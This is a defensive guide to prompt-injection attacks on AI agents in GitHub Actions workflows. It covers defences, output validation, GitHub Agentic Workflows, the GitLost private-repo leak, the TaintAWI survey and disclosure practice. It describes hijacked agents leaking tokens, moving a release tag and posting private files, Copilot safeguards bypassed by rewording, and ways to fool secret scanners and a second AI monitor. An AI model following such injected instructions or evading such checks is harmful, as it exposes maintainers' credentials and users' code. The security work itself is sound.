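Removing Markdown files stops the six attacks that depend on instruction files, but the description still reaches the agent. It also causes one task to fail. The first three defences together cause only one failure, so tool restriction and Markdown removal probably fail on the same task. The author filter stops the remaining attacks by turning outsiders away, which is why another task fails.

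Preventing the agent from merging limits the damage an attack can do. The token still leaks and the review is still wrong, so the researchers count all nine attacks as successful. That count is fair, but it understates the value of this defence to a project whose worst outcome would be an automatic merge of malicious code.

These fractions show how many of nine selected attacks a defence covers, and the researchers warn against reading them as general success rates. They also weight every attack equally. Removing Markdown files scores better because it leaves three attacks, while restricting tools leaves five. But restricting tools stopped every theft, whereas removing Markdown files still let a token leak through the description. A project more concerned about stolen credentials than poor reviews should therefore prefer restricting tools.

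The baseline of nine out of nine also depends on the choice of models. In the tests without defences, GPT-4o mini was the only model that disclosed the repository token when a description contained a request for it. Claude Opus 4.7 resisted every attempt at theft or misdirection and was vulnerable only to the attack on the bill. A project that uses a stronger model would have a baseline well below nine.

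However, the attacks were not designed to get around the defences. The restriction on tools worked against attacks written for a shell, and Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that other routes to a credential may remain open. Microsoft's route, through the file-reading tool, needed no shell. Results also differ between research teams. Daelman reports that Aikido could almost always get a privileged token from a claude-code-action workflow open to everyone, whereas Isbarov and colleagues failed on such a workflow with all three Claude models they tried. The two teams used different attacks and probably different model versions.

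### A pull request reviewer, cut step by step

Many reviewers start with more access than they need. In this example, the reviewer's job token can change code and comment on pull requests, and the checkout step has saved a copy of the token. The reviewer has an unrestricted shell and an open network connection. An earlier step has logged in to the project's cloud account, detailed output is on, and all the project's workflows share the same model key. The table lists changes that remove this access, roughly in order of how much each one burdens the project.

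| Cut | What a hijacked agent loses | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off detailed output | Automatic copies of its file reads in the public log | Information that helps with debugging |
| Don't save the checkout credential | The copy of the token on disk | Git commands that need to log in to GitHub |
| Move the cloud login to another job | The cloud credential file | Checks against the project's cloud services |
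| Use a separate model key with a spending limit | The ability to exhaust the budget of other workflows | Reviews stop when the money runs out |
| Make the token read-only for code | The ability to push changes | The ability to commit a fix |
| Replace the shell with tools for reading the change and commenting | Commands that search the runner for credentials | The ability to run tests or reproduce a bug |
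| Limit file reading to the project's folder | System files that expose the model key | Files that the build creates elsewhere |
| Allow only the model provider and GitHub on the network | Direct connections to other hosts | Online documentation and package information |
| Let a separate job post the review | The token for posting on GitHub | Back-and-forth discussion during a run |

The first four cuts take little work and hardly affect a review, so a maintainer has no good reason to put them off. The cloud login has to stay if the reviewer calls its model through a cloud service, as in Wiz's test, but the maintainer should then use a cloud account that can only call the model. A separate model key also makes misuse easier to spot. Microsoft advises watching each key for unfamiliar addresses and sudden increases in traffic.

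Removing shell access is the first restriction that many maintainers will notice, because a reviewing agent that can run tests may find bugs that are hard to see from the code alone. The project can recover most of this benefit by running the tests in a separate job without secrets and giving the agent the results.

The results are still untrusted text, because a stranger's code can print anything. Isbarov and colleagues attacked an agent that repairs failing tests. They put instructions in a test's error message, and in all five runs Claude moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit. Anyone who then installed the release by its tag would have received altered code. The attack worked only from the repository owner's account, because the workflow's condition relies on information that GitHub leaves out for forks. The agent could move the tag because it could run Git commands, which a reviewer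 without a shell could not do.

The network restriction is worth having but is weaker than it looks. It blocks direct connections to an attacker's server and to sites such as Hugging Face, but it can't block GitHub, where the review has to appear. Even when a separate job posts the comment, the comment contains whatever the agent wrote, which could include a key it has read.

Even with all these limits in place, the model key is still on the runner, in the memory of the program that calls the model. An action author could remove it by sending model requests through a separate service that adds the key. The agent's tools could then never read the key, although a hijacked agent could still spend the project's money through the service. Few volunteers could build and maintain such a service for one repository, but an action author could do it once for thousands of repositories.

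Microsoft points maintainers to GitHub Agentic Workflows as a design that strictly isolates untrusted content from the environment in which the agent runs. Isolation can protect a key that the agent never needs to see, but not material that the agent is allowed to read. The *GitLost* leak came from GitHub Agentic Workflows, so a reviewing agent for a public project should have no access to private repositories.

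## Controlling what the agent's output is allowed to change

Limiting an agent's tools doesn't block the prompt-to-script path, where a later script causes the damage by using the agent's answer without checking it. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 actions and found that more than a third make a model's answer available to later steps.

### Repairing the Codex issue labeler

The workflow that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository has this weakness. In the simplified version, the second job's script attaches every label the model returns, and nothing checks that the maintainers wanted the workflow to use those labels.

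The script already takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event, so a stranger can't redirect the labels to another issue. It also puts each label in quotation marks, which stops the shell from running part of a label as a command but doesn't stop the script from applying the wrong label.

A wrong label is usually a nuisance, but some labels signal approval or trigger actions. In the kubestellar/console project, for example, `triage/accepted` means that the maintainers have accepted an issue for work. Other projects start an agent when someone applies a certain label. GitHub normally doesn't start a new workflow for changes made with a job's own GITHUB_TOKEN, but a project loses this protection if the script uses a personal token instead.

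Suppose a hostile issue persuades the model to return two labels, "bug" and "accepted". Four changes would contain the damage.

1. **Fix the list of permitted labels.** The maintainers choose, say, eight labels that only describe an issue, such as "bug" and "documentation". They leave out any label that approves work or starts another workflow. The list has to be in the script, because a list that appears only in the prompt is a request to the model.

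2. **Give the answer a type.** The answer may contain one field, with at most three entries, each of which must be one of the eight names. There is no field for an explanation, where a stranger's text could reappear. Many model services can hold a model to such a format, which reduces malformed answers.

3. **Validate the answer outside the model.** An ordinary script checks the format, the number of entries and each name. If anything is wrong, it applies no labels and leaves the issue for a maintainer. Here it would reject "accepted" and also withhold "bug", since one forbidden label is a reason to doubt the rest. The script should also read each entry whole. The simplified version splits its input at spaces, so it would treat "good first issue" as three labels.

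4. **Give write permission only to the job that applies the labels.** The Codex workflow already uses two jobs, but the separation protects the issue only if the model's job has a read-only token. The validation belongs in the second job, because a hijacked agent with a shell could tamper with a check on its own runner.

With eight permitted labels and at most three per issue, the number of possible results is

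1 + 8 + 28 + 56 = 93,

counting no label, one, two and three. A maintainer can decide in advance whether any of these results would be harmful. The limit also makes the labels a poor way to smuggle out information, since a choice among 93 results carries less than seven bits, or about one character. A public comment can carry a whole key or file.

A stranger can still get a crash report labelled as a documentation request, since the labels have to depend on the issue's text.

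### Answers that don't fit a list

Agents also write comments, propose code and suggest commands, and scripts can check much less about these.

| Output | What a script can check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Label or priority | Whether the value is on the list | Whether the value suits the issue |
| Public comment | Length, links, mentions of users, known secrets | Whether the text is true or contains private material |
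| Code change | Which files changed, and by how much | Whether the new code is safe |
| Command | Whether it exactly matches an approved command | Whether an unfamiliar command is harmless |

A workflow should never run a command that the model composed from a stranger's text. The maintainer can instead define a few named operations, such as rerunning the tests, and write the command for each. The model then chooses a name, which the script can treat like a label.

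The script can reject any code change that touches workflow files, instruction files or release settings. This boundary is strict, but it does not check the quality of other changes.

### How GitHub's product separates requests from changes

GitHub Agentic Workflows provides much of this separation ready-made. A maintainer writes a Markdown file with settings at the top and instructions for the agent below, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary GitHub workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reported the product's general release in November 2026.

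GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a design in which the agent's job has read-only permissions, so the agent can't, for example, open a pull request itself. Instead, a component called SafeOutputs saves the agent's request and proposed code as files. After the agent finishes, other jobs check these files before a job with write permission creates the pull request. A hijacked agent can therefore request a harmful change but can't make it directly.

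Some of the checks are ordinary code. They can limit the number of pull requests, remove links to sites that the maintainer has not approved, and replace known secrets with asterisks. The check for secrets finds only exact matches, so it would miss a key that the agent had altered. Microsoft's researchers got past GitHub's scanner by altering a key in this way.

In another check, a second AI agent examines the saved output, the code change and the original prompt for leaked credentials, malicious code and actions outside the task. It has no write permission and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. It can recognise problems that a fixed rule can't describe. But by default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, and the attacker's text can reach it through the material it examines, so an attack that fools the first agent may well fool the second. Maintainers can add conventional security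 scanners, which don't share that weakness.

For supported engines, the design can also keep the model key in a separate proxy, but GitHub warns that code running beside the agent may still be able to use the proxy.

GitHub also cleans a stranger's text before the agent reads it, for instance by removing control characters and disabling HTML tags. Its documentation describes the result as "Safe for AI consumption", which is an overstatement because instructions in plain English pass through unchanged.

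The maintainer still makes several decisions that determine how much protection the design gives.

| Part of the workflow | GitHub's protection | What the maintainer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent reads | In public repositories, a filter on the agent's GitHub tools admits only content from owners, members and collaborators by default | Whether to lower the filter so that the agent can read strangers' issues |
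| Pull requests from forks | They don't start the workflow by default | Which forks to allow |
| The agent's access | Read-only job and a list of permitted sites | Which extra tokens to supply, and what they can read |
| Requested changes | Separate jobs apply only the types of change that the maintainer has declared | Which types to declare, and how many of each |
| Suspicious output | A threat check before anything takes effect | Whether a finding blocks the output or sends it for review |

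The filter is a good default, but it conflicts with the main reason for having a triage agent. A project that wants the agent to read newcomers' issues has to lower it. The setting on forks comes from GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, and GitHub describes the choice between blocking and review on its product page.

A maintainer can also bypass the separation. According to InfoQ, GitHub's protections don't cover custom jobs that the maintainer adds, or write permissions granted directly to the agent. The compiler's strict mode rejects such write permissions. Custom jobs need the same checks as the Codex script, because they may act on the agent's answer with their own credentials.

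### GitLost, a leak through a permitted comment

In July 2026, Noma Security showed that an agent can leak private material without making any unauthorised change. Levi, the company's research lead, set up an Agentic Workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and comment publicly on the issue.

The test issue looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. Its requests included a question about the contents of a file in a private repository. After an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in its reply.

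GitHub Copilot's safeguards initially blocked the request. They failed when Levi added a connecting word that made it look like a continuation of the existing task, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). Noma used only its own repositories. Cross found no confirmed use of the attack against a real organisation as of 7 September (*GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, 2026).

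The leak was possible because the workflow had read access to the private repository. A job's ordinary GITHUB_TOKEN works only for its own repository, so the workflow must have held a credential with broader access. Levi notes in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that the workflow met all three conditions of the lethal trifecta.

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions. The second description is closer to the mechanism, because the same issue could not have exposed the private file if the agent had been unable to read it. GitHub's documentation also says that its staged design can't protect against badly allocated permissions. But GitHub's compiler already rejects some dangerous settings, and GitHub could help further by warning maintainers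 who combine public input, public comments and a token for private repositories.

GitHub has said little in public. Noma reported the flaw before publishing, and Levi's team proposed adding a note to GitHub's documentation about the danger of sharing keys between repositories. By 8 July, GitHub had not added the note or responded to The Register, a technology news site.

GitHub's standard output checks probably would not have caught the leak. A single comment is within any reasonable limit. The private README was ordinary text, so a search for known secrets would have had nothing to match, and the comment didn't need a link to another site. The AI threat check might have flagged the answer for going beyond the task, but it mainly looks for credentials and malicious code, and it would have had to identify the text as coming from a private repository.

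Under a stricter rule, the workflow could block an agent's free-text output from being published for the rest of a run once the agent has read anything private. This rule would not depend on recognising the text. GitHub is well placed to enforce it because a gateway already handles the agent's requests to read GitHub content. The rule would also block harmless replies that drew on private material, so some organisations would find it too restrictive.

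Even then, blocking the comment might be too late, because GitHub saves the agent's output as a downloadable file before the threat check runs. On a public repository, any signed-in user can normally download such files. Secret redaction happens before the upload but wouldn't remove the contents of a private README. An agent that handles public issues should therefore have a token that works only for the repository containing those issues. Levi also recommends narrow permissions and limits on what an agent may post in public.

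### How often authors rely on written warnings

Many maintainers try to control the agent's output by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as a warning to ignore instructions in an issue. In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) measured how often GitHub Agentic Workflows include such sentences. They collected 1,248 workflow files from 276 repositories with at least ten GitHub stars and read a random sample of 294 closely.

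Only 9.4% of the 288 files with final labels (about 27) explicitly addressed prompt injection, and a quarter contained a safety instruction of any kind. By contrast, 97.6% described the agent's task and 95.8% the output it should produce.

The study shows that few workflow writers use warnings, and that those who do place them in long documents. The median file had 556.5 words of instructions. The figures don't show how many workflows are unprotected. The researchers read only the instructions in each file, not the settings above them, so a workflow with strict permissions and no warning would count among the other 90.6%. Some workflows also never read a stranger's text.

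Of the 365 projects that passed the popularity filter, 108 used at least one workflow whose Markdown source was in another repository. Whoever writes a shared workflow may therefore be choosing the safeguards for projects they have never seen.

Khelifi and colleagues suggest that developers consider adding defences against prompt injection where they apply. This is reasonable advice, because a warning to the model takes very little effort to add and may make some attacks fail. But nothing in the workflow enforces the warning if the model does not follow it, and an attacker can usually read it in a public repository and word an attack to get around it. In GitLost, a change of wording was enough to overcome safeguards that had worked a moment earlier.

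The kubestellar/console workflow enforces only some of its limits on the agent. It starts when someone assigns an issue. Its instructions tell the agent to act only if the assignee is Copilot and the issue already has a particular label, but these conditions hold only if the model follows them. SafeOutputs enforces a limit of three labels on requests that go through it, though the settings don't name which ones. The settings also give the workflow direct permission to write to issues.

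Neither condition requires a language model. The workflow could check the assignee and the label before the agent starts, and the labels to add are always the same two, so a short script could replace the agent. Where a task does need a model, maintainers can check, for each "never" or "only" in the prompt, whether anything would stop the agent if it ignored that instruction.

### When a person should approve the output

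Human approval is worth the delay when a mistake is hard to reverse or when other people will run the result, as with merging code, publishing a release or changing a workflow. It is also worth the delay before an agent that has read private material posts a public comment, because deleting the comment doesn't remove the copies people have already made. Requiring approval for every label would defeat the purpose of automatic labelling, and a maintainer can undo a wrong label in seconds.

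Changes to the agent's instructions need approval too, since they affect every later run. The dotnet/runtime project, which develops Microsoft's .NET platform, has three connected workflows. The first investigates failing tests every 12 hours and files issues. The second reads those issues and proposes repairs as draft pull requests. The third reviews the results daily and proposes better instructions for the other two, but the new instructions take effect only after human review and a merge.

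Khelifi and colleagues describe one occasion when this arrangement worked well. An agent tried to change a cryptography test for a particular platform, and the maintainers, who knew something about the test that the agent did not, rejected the change. The third workflow then proposed a rule that would refer such cases to the code's owners, and the project adopted it in a reviewed pull request.

The example also shows how text can gain trust as it moves through a project. If a stranger's words influenced the first agent, they could reappear in an issue posted by the project's own automation account. A second agent that trusts this account might then follow them. Maintainers should treat an agent's issues as untrusted input to other agents until a person has read them.

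Approving the agent's output has an advantage over approving a run before it starts, because the reviewer can see the actual comment or code change and the workflow can apply exactly the version they approved.

A reviewer can realistically notice a change to an unexpected file, a comment that names a private project, or a reply that has little to do with the issue. Subtle faults are much harder to notice. A maintainer without the relevant expertise could easily approve the flawed comparison that GitInject planted in Flask. A reviewer is also unlikely to spot a key that the agent has encoded, or the absence of a warning it should have given.

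To help reviewers, the workflow should show the complete change before the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent may have written the summary to reassure them. It should also list which repositories the agent read and who wrote the text that started the run. In Noma's test, a private repository's name in that list would have been easier to notice than a few familiar-looking lines in a comment. Limiting how many changes an agent can propose also helps, since a volunteer who reads two pull requests carefully may skim twenty.

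## Checking a workflow for exposure, and what a survey of 13,392 found

A maintainer can find many of these weaknesses by reading the workflow file, without running the agent or writing an attack. The maintainer lists what strangers can write, follows that text to every prompt and script it reaches, and looks for a check that stops a stranger on the way. Wang and colleagues automated this method in a tool called TaintAWI and ran it on 13,392 workflows. They report how often such paths are open, and whether action authors or maintainers wrote the checks that close them.

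### Following a stranger's text by hand

`summary.yml`, a template GitHub published for summarising new issues, is a good example. The workflow starts when anyone opens an issue. It puts the issue's title and body into a prompt for GitHub's ai-inference action, which returns a short summary. A shell command then posts the summary as a comment.

A stranger controls the issue's title and body. That text goes into the prompt and influences the model's answer, which carries it into the shell command. Neither the action nor the workflow checks who opened the issue, so anyone who can open one can get text into the command.

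Until late February 2026, the last step could do much more harm than post a misleading comment, because the shell could run part of the model's answer as a command. GitHub pasted the answer between single quotation marks in the command before the shell read it, so an apostrophe in the answer would end the quoted text early and the shell could run what followed. The job's token could write to issues. Even a harmless summary containing "doesn't" could break the command. GitHub's corrected template passes the answer through an environment variable, so the shell no longer interprets it, but a stranger can still influence what the comment says.

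| Question | Where to look first | What a reviewer can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can a stranger write? | Titles, descriptions and comments on issues and pull requests | Branch names, commit messages, and steps that pass on the whole event as one block of data |
| Where does the text go? | The prompt of each action that calls a model, then every step that uses the answer | Answers that travel through files, environment variables or another job |
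| What stops a stranger? | A caller check in the action, or a condition in the workflow | A check whose setting admits everyone |

The reviewer has to follow each value in the model's answer separately. In Google's example workflow for scheduled triage, Gemini read a batch of issues and returned issue numbers with labels for each. The script validated the labels but didn't check that the numbers belonged to the batch, so an attacker could use one issue to change the labels on an unrelated issue or pull request. More than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

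### How TaintAWI automates the review

Programmers call this kind of tracing taint analysis. The tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports any tainted data that reaches a sensitive operation without passing an adequate check.

TaintAWI starts from a record of which inputs of an action are prompts, which outputs come from a model, and whether the action can check its caller. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract these records from the files and documentation of 1,033 actions. They checked 100 of the records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries. For the most widely used actions, they reviewed all the entries themselves.

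The tool then turns each workflow into a graph of its steps and the values that pass between them. For the Codex labelling workflow, the graph connects the issue's title to the prompt, the model's answer to the second job, and the second job's script to the command that adds the label.

Conventional taint analysis would stop tracking a stranger's text at the model, because the model's answer isn't a copy of the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore treat every answer to a tainted prompt as tainted. This will sometimes overstate the stranger's influence, but it is the safest assumption for a tool that can't predict the model's answer.

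When the researchers turned off this rule, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496 cases they eventually judged exploitable. When they instead removed the links that carry values between steps and jobs, it found 89. A maintainer who reads each step in isolation would probably miss most of the same problems.

Finally, TaintAWI discards paths blocked by an effective check, such as a condition that admits only collaborators. A caller check set to accept everyone doesn't count as effective.

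TaintAWI would probably not flag a workflow in which the agent fetches untrusted text itself. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent retrieve the issue with a restricted command. The agent still reads the stranger's words, but TaintAWI doesn't list an issue number as a source. It would probably also miss a hostile CLAUDE.md, because its listed sources are all data from GitHub events.

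### What the survey found

TaintAWI flagged 519 of the 13,392 workflows. Wang and colleagues reviewed each one by hand, rejected 23 as false alarms and judged the other 496 exploitable. Those 496 are 3.7% of the total and come from 440 repositories.

"Exploitable" means that an outsider's text can reach the agent or a later script without an effective check. A model might still not follow that text, and the Claude models that Isbarov and colleagues tested on an open triage workflow didn't. Some of the 496 workflows may be abandoned. The researchers gave priority to 187 of the 343 previously unreported cases because they were in repositories with at least one star or one successful workflow run, which implies that the other 156 were in repositories with neither.

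In other respects, 3.7% may be too low. The researchers collected workflows for all 1,033 actions they found in GitHub's AI category and through searches, but they classified 301 of them as not using a language model, so the total seems to include workflows with no model to attack. The survey also left out workflows that run an agent's command-line program directly instead of through an action.

In 86.5% of the exploitable cases, the stranger's text came from the title or body of an issue. A prompt-to-script path appeared in 419 cases (84.5%) and a prompt-to-agent path in 103, with 26 workflows in both groups. The high prompt-to-script count is weak evidence that later scripts are the main danger, because a single action, ai-inference, produced 393 of those cases. Wang and colleagues class ai-inference as a plain model call without agent tools, so under their rules it can produce only prompt-to-script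 cases. The other 103 cases all have a prompt-to-agent path, and only 26 of them also have a prompt-to-script path. Maintainers who use a coding agent should therefore look first at what the agent itself can do.

The ai-inference figures date from the spring of 2026, before GitHub (2026) retired GitHub Models, the service that the action called by default, on 30 July. One of Willison's (2026) own workflows failed as a result, and many of the 393 workflows have probably stopped working too. The unsafe script is still in each file, however, and would become dangerous again if the maintainer connected another model. Excluding workflows that use ai-inference, the survey found 103 exploitable cases among 12,597 workflows, or 0.8%. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since the retirement.

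### Whose checks blocked the path

Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a workflow restrict who can start them, but that count weights obscure and popular actions equally. Both claude-code-action and codex-action offer this restriction, and together they account for about three quarters of the uses of the ten most popular AI actions. A typical workflow is therefore more likely to have the restriction available than the count suggests.

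Before considering any checks, TaintAWI found a risky path in 881 workflows.

| Check that blocked the path | Workflows | Share of the 881 |
|---|---|---|
| The action's check only | 306 | 34.7% |
| A check the maintainer wrote only | 27 | 3.1% |
| Both | 29 | 3.3% |
| No effective check | 519 | 58.9% |

Checks built into the actions protected 335 workflows, and checks written by maintainers protected 56. If the actions had included no checks and maintainers had changed nothing else, TaintAWI would have reported 825 workflows instead of 519. The real difference would be smaller, because some maintainers would have noticed the gap and written their own checks.

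These figures are good evidence that checks work best when action authors build them. They are weaker evidence about defaults, because Wang and colleagues don't separate maintainers who left a closed default unchanged from those who chose which accounts to permit. Both groups relied on the action author's check, but only the first would have been protected without thinking about it.

### Why the comparison between actions can't settle the question

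The share of exploitable workflows varies greatly by action. The percentages below come from dividing the survey's confirmed cases by the number of workflows found for each action.

| Action | Caller check | Workflows | Exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | None | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |
| run-gemini-cli | None | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| claude-code-base-action | None | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
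| codex-action | On by default | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| claude-code-action | On by default | 5,212 | 13 | 0.25% |

The three actions without a check have the three highest rates, and the rate for ai-inference is about 200 times that for claude-code-action. Defaults are a plausible cause. A maintainer who installs claude-code-action has to change a setting before strangers can start it, but one who installs ai-inference has to write a condition to keep them out, and may never realise it's necessary.

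But people also use these actions for different jobs. GitHub's tutorial for ai-inference runs it whenever someone opens an issue, to see whether a bug report contains enough information. A check for write access would make that workflow useless to the public it serves. If ai-inference had such a check, many maintainers would presumably turn it off, as the maintainers of Cline and Codex did with theirs.

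TaintAWI can also trace more of what happens around ai-inference than around claude-code-action. ai-inference receives only the text that the workflow file gives it, and the workflow needs a separate script to use the answer. claude-code-action can collect a thread itself when someone mentions Claude, and can post its own reply. A workflow that uses it this way may contain no issue text for TaintAWI to trace, so the low figure for claude-code-action partly reflects TaintAWI's limits.

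Copying is another possible explanation. Files named `summary.yml` recur in the survey's results, and Wang and colleagues found that 93 of the 519 reports reused the old version of GitHub's template. GitHub's correction didn't reach these projects because a copied file doesn't change when the original does. When an action's author fixes the action itself, the fix can reach every project that follows the action's current version.

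The template accounts for only part of the cluster. Even if all 93 were genuine cases, removing them would leave 300 exploitable workflows out of 702, or 43%. Some of those 300 may have come from other examples, since GitHub published several for maintainers to "easily copy and paste", and most projects needed no separate model key to run them.

Comparing the two Anthropic actions is fairer, because they run the same agent and only one checks the caller. The rate is about 35 times higher for the one without a check. But projects that choose the simpler action may also be more likely to write prompts containing issue text, which TaintAWI can trace. The rate for codex-action is 11 times that for claude-code-action, although both check the caller, so something besides the check must matter.

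The comparison of 881 workflows with a risky path is better evidence than any of these ratios. An action's check protected 335 of them, and a maintainer's check protected 56. Because all 881 had a risky path, differences in how people use the actions matter less. A cleaner test would count exposed workflows before and after an action author added a closed default to an existing action.

### What other scanners find

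Wang and colleagues ran four other tools on the same workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner and the security company Aikido's OpenGrep rules look for suspicious patterns in each workflow file. CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, and Argus, a research tool, are general taint analysers. The researchers gave these two a list of AI prompts to watch, but no rule for following a model's answer.

| Tool | Workflows flagged | Confirmed cases found, of 496 |
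|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |

TaintAWI was bound to get a perfect score, because all 496 cases came from its own reports. Most of the gap between TaintAWI and the other tools comes from prompt-to-script cases, which the other tools had no rules to find. They found between 64% and 76% of the 103 cases with a prompt-to-agent path.

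To look for cases that TaintAWI had missed, the researchers sampled 100 workflows for each of the four other tools, choosing ones that only that tool, and not TaintAWI, had flagged. They judged 13 of the 400 exploitable. The four tools flagged roughly 5,700 workflows outside the confirmed set, counting a workflow once for each tool that flagged it. At the same rate, TaintAWI would have missed about 185 cases, or fewer once duplicates are removed. This is a rough estimate, and it can't include cases that every tool missed.

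False alarms are a serious burden for someone scanning thousands of repositories, but less so for a project with three workflows. Even the noisiest scanner flagged only about one workflow in six. A small project is at greater risk of taking a clean result as proof of safety when the scanner did not check what happens to the model's answer.

This kind of analysis is fast enough for GitHub to offer to everyone. TaintAWI processed all 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes, using little more than one processor core on average. GitHub could run a similar check whenever someone saves a workflow and show a warning beside the risky line. That would reach maintainers who don't know to look for a scanner.

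### Why a simulated test can miss a real leak

Reading the workflow file can show that an attack path is open, but not what an agent will do or which credentials it will find on the runner. Many researchers test agents in simulators, which intercept their commands and return made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live GitHub runs.

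The researchers wrote ten attack tasks. Six depended on something that exists only on a real runner, such as the token that the checkout step saves. Two asked for things that the real sandbox or network restrictions would block, and two were controls that a simulator could represent faithfully. Combining the tasks with five models and two kinds of job gave 69 cases they could compare across all three simulators and the live system.

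| Simulator | Real successes missed, of 14 | Real failures predicted as successes, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did, but they detected none of the successful attacks. Since 55 of the 69 live attacks failed, always predicting that an attack would fail would also be right 79.7% of the time. A maintainer should therefore check how many successful attacks a test catches before relying on its overall accuracy.

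The misses occurred because no checkout had taken place in the simulation. When an agent followed an instruction to read the saved token, the simulated shell returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo's false alarms occurred when it allowed actions that the real sandbox or network would have blocked.

These miss rates shouldn't be applied to simulators in general. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that more than half the tasks depended on runner details that the three programs weren't designed to reproduce, and they expect that adding those details would narrow the gap. Simulation is also much faster. GitInject's offline mode rebuilds the prompt and sends it straight to the model in under five seconds, while a live run takes one or two minutes. A team can use the offline mode to check whether a model follows an instruction, then use a live run to see what the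 model can reach.

### A review that a small project can afford

A volunteer with two or three AI workflows can check them without reproducing this research. The first four steps below require only reading and small edits, and should fit into an evening.

1. Search the workflow folder for every action or command that calls a model, including calls inside shared workflows from other repositories. Delete any workflow that nobody uses, such as one that stopped working when GitHub Models closed.

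2. For each workflow that remains, write down what a stranger can put into it, every prompt and script that the text reaches, and the check that stops a stranger. If there is no check and the task doesn't depend on the public starting it, restrict it to accounts with write access.

3. Stop the checkout step from saving its token, which cost nothing in the GitInject tests, and remove any tool that the agent doesn't need.

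4. Wherever a script uses the model's answer, pass the answer through an environment variable and check each value against a fixed list. Include issue numbers and file names as well as labels.

5. Get a second opinion from a tool. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor*, from a security company, is an add-on for Claude Code that covers workflows using Claude, Gemini, Codex or ai-inference, and follows references into other files that may contain a hidden agent. Wang and colleagues cite it but didn't include it in their comparison, so their results don't show how much it misses.

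6. Test the caller check in a temporary public copy of the repository that contains no real secrets. From a second account without write access, open an issue with a harmless request, such as adding a particular word to the reply. Note whether the agent starts, whether it follows the request, and what appears in the log. Public archives can preserve the issue after the copy is gone, so it shouldn't contain a working attack.

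The maintainer should repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever someone edits the workflow or the vendor changes what the agent reads. GitInject can automate the live test for a project that wants to run it often. Adding a workflow to GitInject takes two files and no programming. A project with no time for these checks should let only people with write access start its agents.

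## Receiving a report, repairing the flaw and warning users

A maintainer who finds a flaw by reviewing their own workflows can repair it before anyone else knows about it. When an outsider finds it first, the project needs a private channel for the report and someone to act on it. Cline had a private channel, but nobody acted on Khan's report for 39 days. Many smaller projects have no such channel.

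### From a private report to a public advisory

A public issue is a bad place to report a flaw in an agent workflow. Attackers can read the report, and so can the agent, which might follow any hostile instructions quoted in it. GitHub lets maintainers turn on private vulnerability reporting for a repository. A project can also give an email address for reports in its security policy, usually SECURITY.md.

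| Step | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|
| Open a private reporting channel | A test report from an outside account reaches at least two people |
| Acknowledge each report within a fixed time, such as three working days | The reporter has a dated reply from a named person |
| Disable the workflow | A new issue from an outside account starts no run, and no earlier run is still going |
| Revoke every credential the workflow could reach | The service rejects each old credential when a maintainer tries it |
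| Delete the caches | GitHub lists no entries, and the next release log shows fresh downloads |
| Check recent releases | Each published version matches its source code and a release that a maintainer remembers making |
| Publish an advisory | Anyone can read it without logging in, and it lists the affected dates and versions |

The three-day deadline is a judgement call, but it is realistic even for volunteers, because the first reply only has to confirm that someone has read the report. If the report is plausible, the maintainer should disable the workflow before investigating. The project loses a few days of automatic triage, and the change is easy to reverse. Disabling the workflow in GitHub's settings also avoids a public commit that could alert attackers.

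The maintainer should then save the logs and the text of any suspicious issue or pull request, because the runner no longer exists by this point and an attacker can clean up much of what remains. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes how an attacker can change a pull request's title back to something like "fix typo", close it and delete the agent's comment.

Until the maintainer turns off the workflow, an attacker could steal new credentials in the same way as the old ones. The maintainer has to replace every credential the job could reach, including those in files and those in release jobs that share its cache.

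A project's list of secrets doesn't include every credential an attacker could steal. RyotaK's attack on claude-code-action, for example, could give an attacker a token that belongs to the Claude GitHub App. Maintainers won't find that token in their settings, so they should look for signs that someone used it, such as unfamiliar commits, moved release tags, edited workflows or new access keys.

Maintainers should keep release jobs off until the caches are empty. They should also check past releases back to the day the workflow first accepted input from strangers, which may be months before the report.

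An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and explains what users should do. It can carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue that security scanners use to find vulnerable software. An advisory is worth publishing even if nobody exploited the flaw and users don't need to do anything, because other projects may have copied the vulnerable workflow.

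### Where reports get stuck

In the survey of 13,392 workflows, this procedure often failed at the start. The repository had no private reporting channel in 102 of the 187 cases (55%) that Wang and colleagues prioritized. In those cases, the researchers withheld the technical details and asked the maintainers to set up a channel.

The researchers formally reported the other 85 cases through GitHub's private advisories, email or the project's own channel. They received 26 responses, and maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. If all the responses were to these 85 reports, the response rate was 31%.

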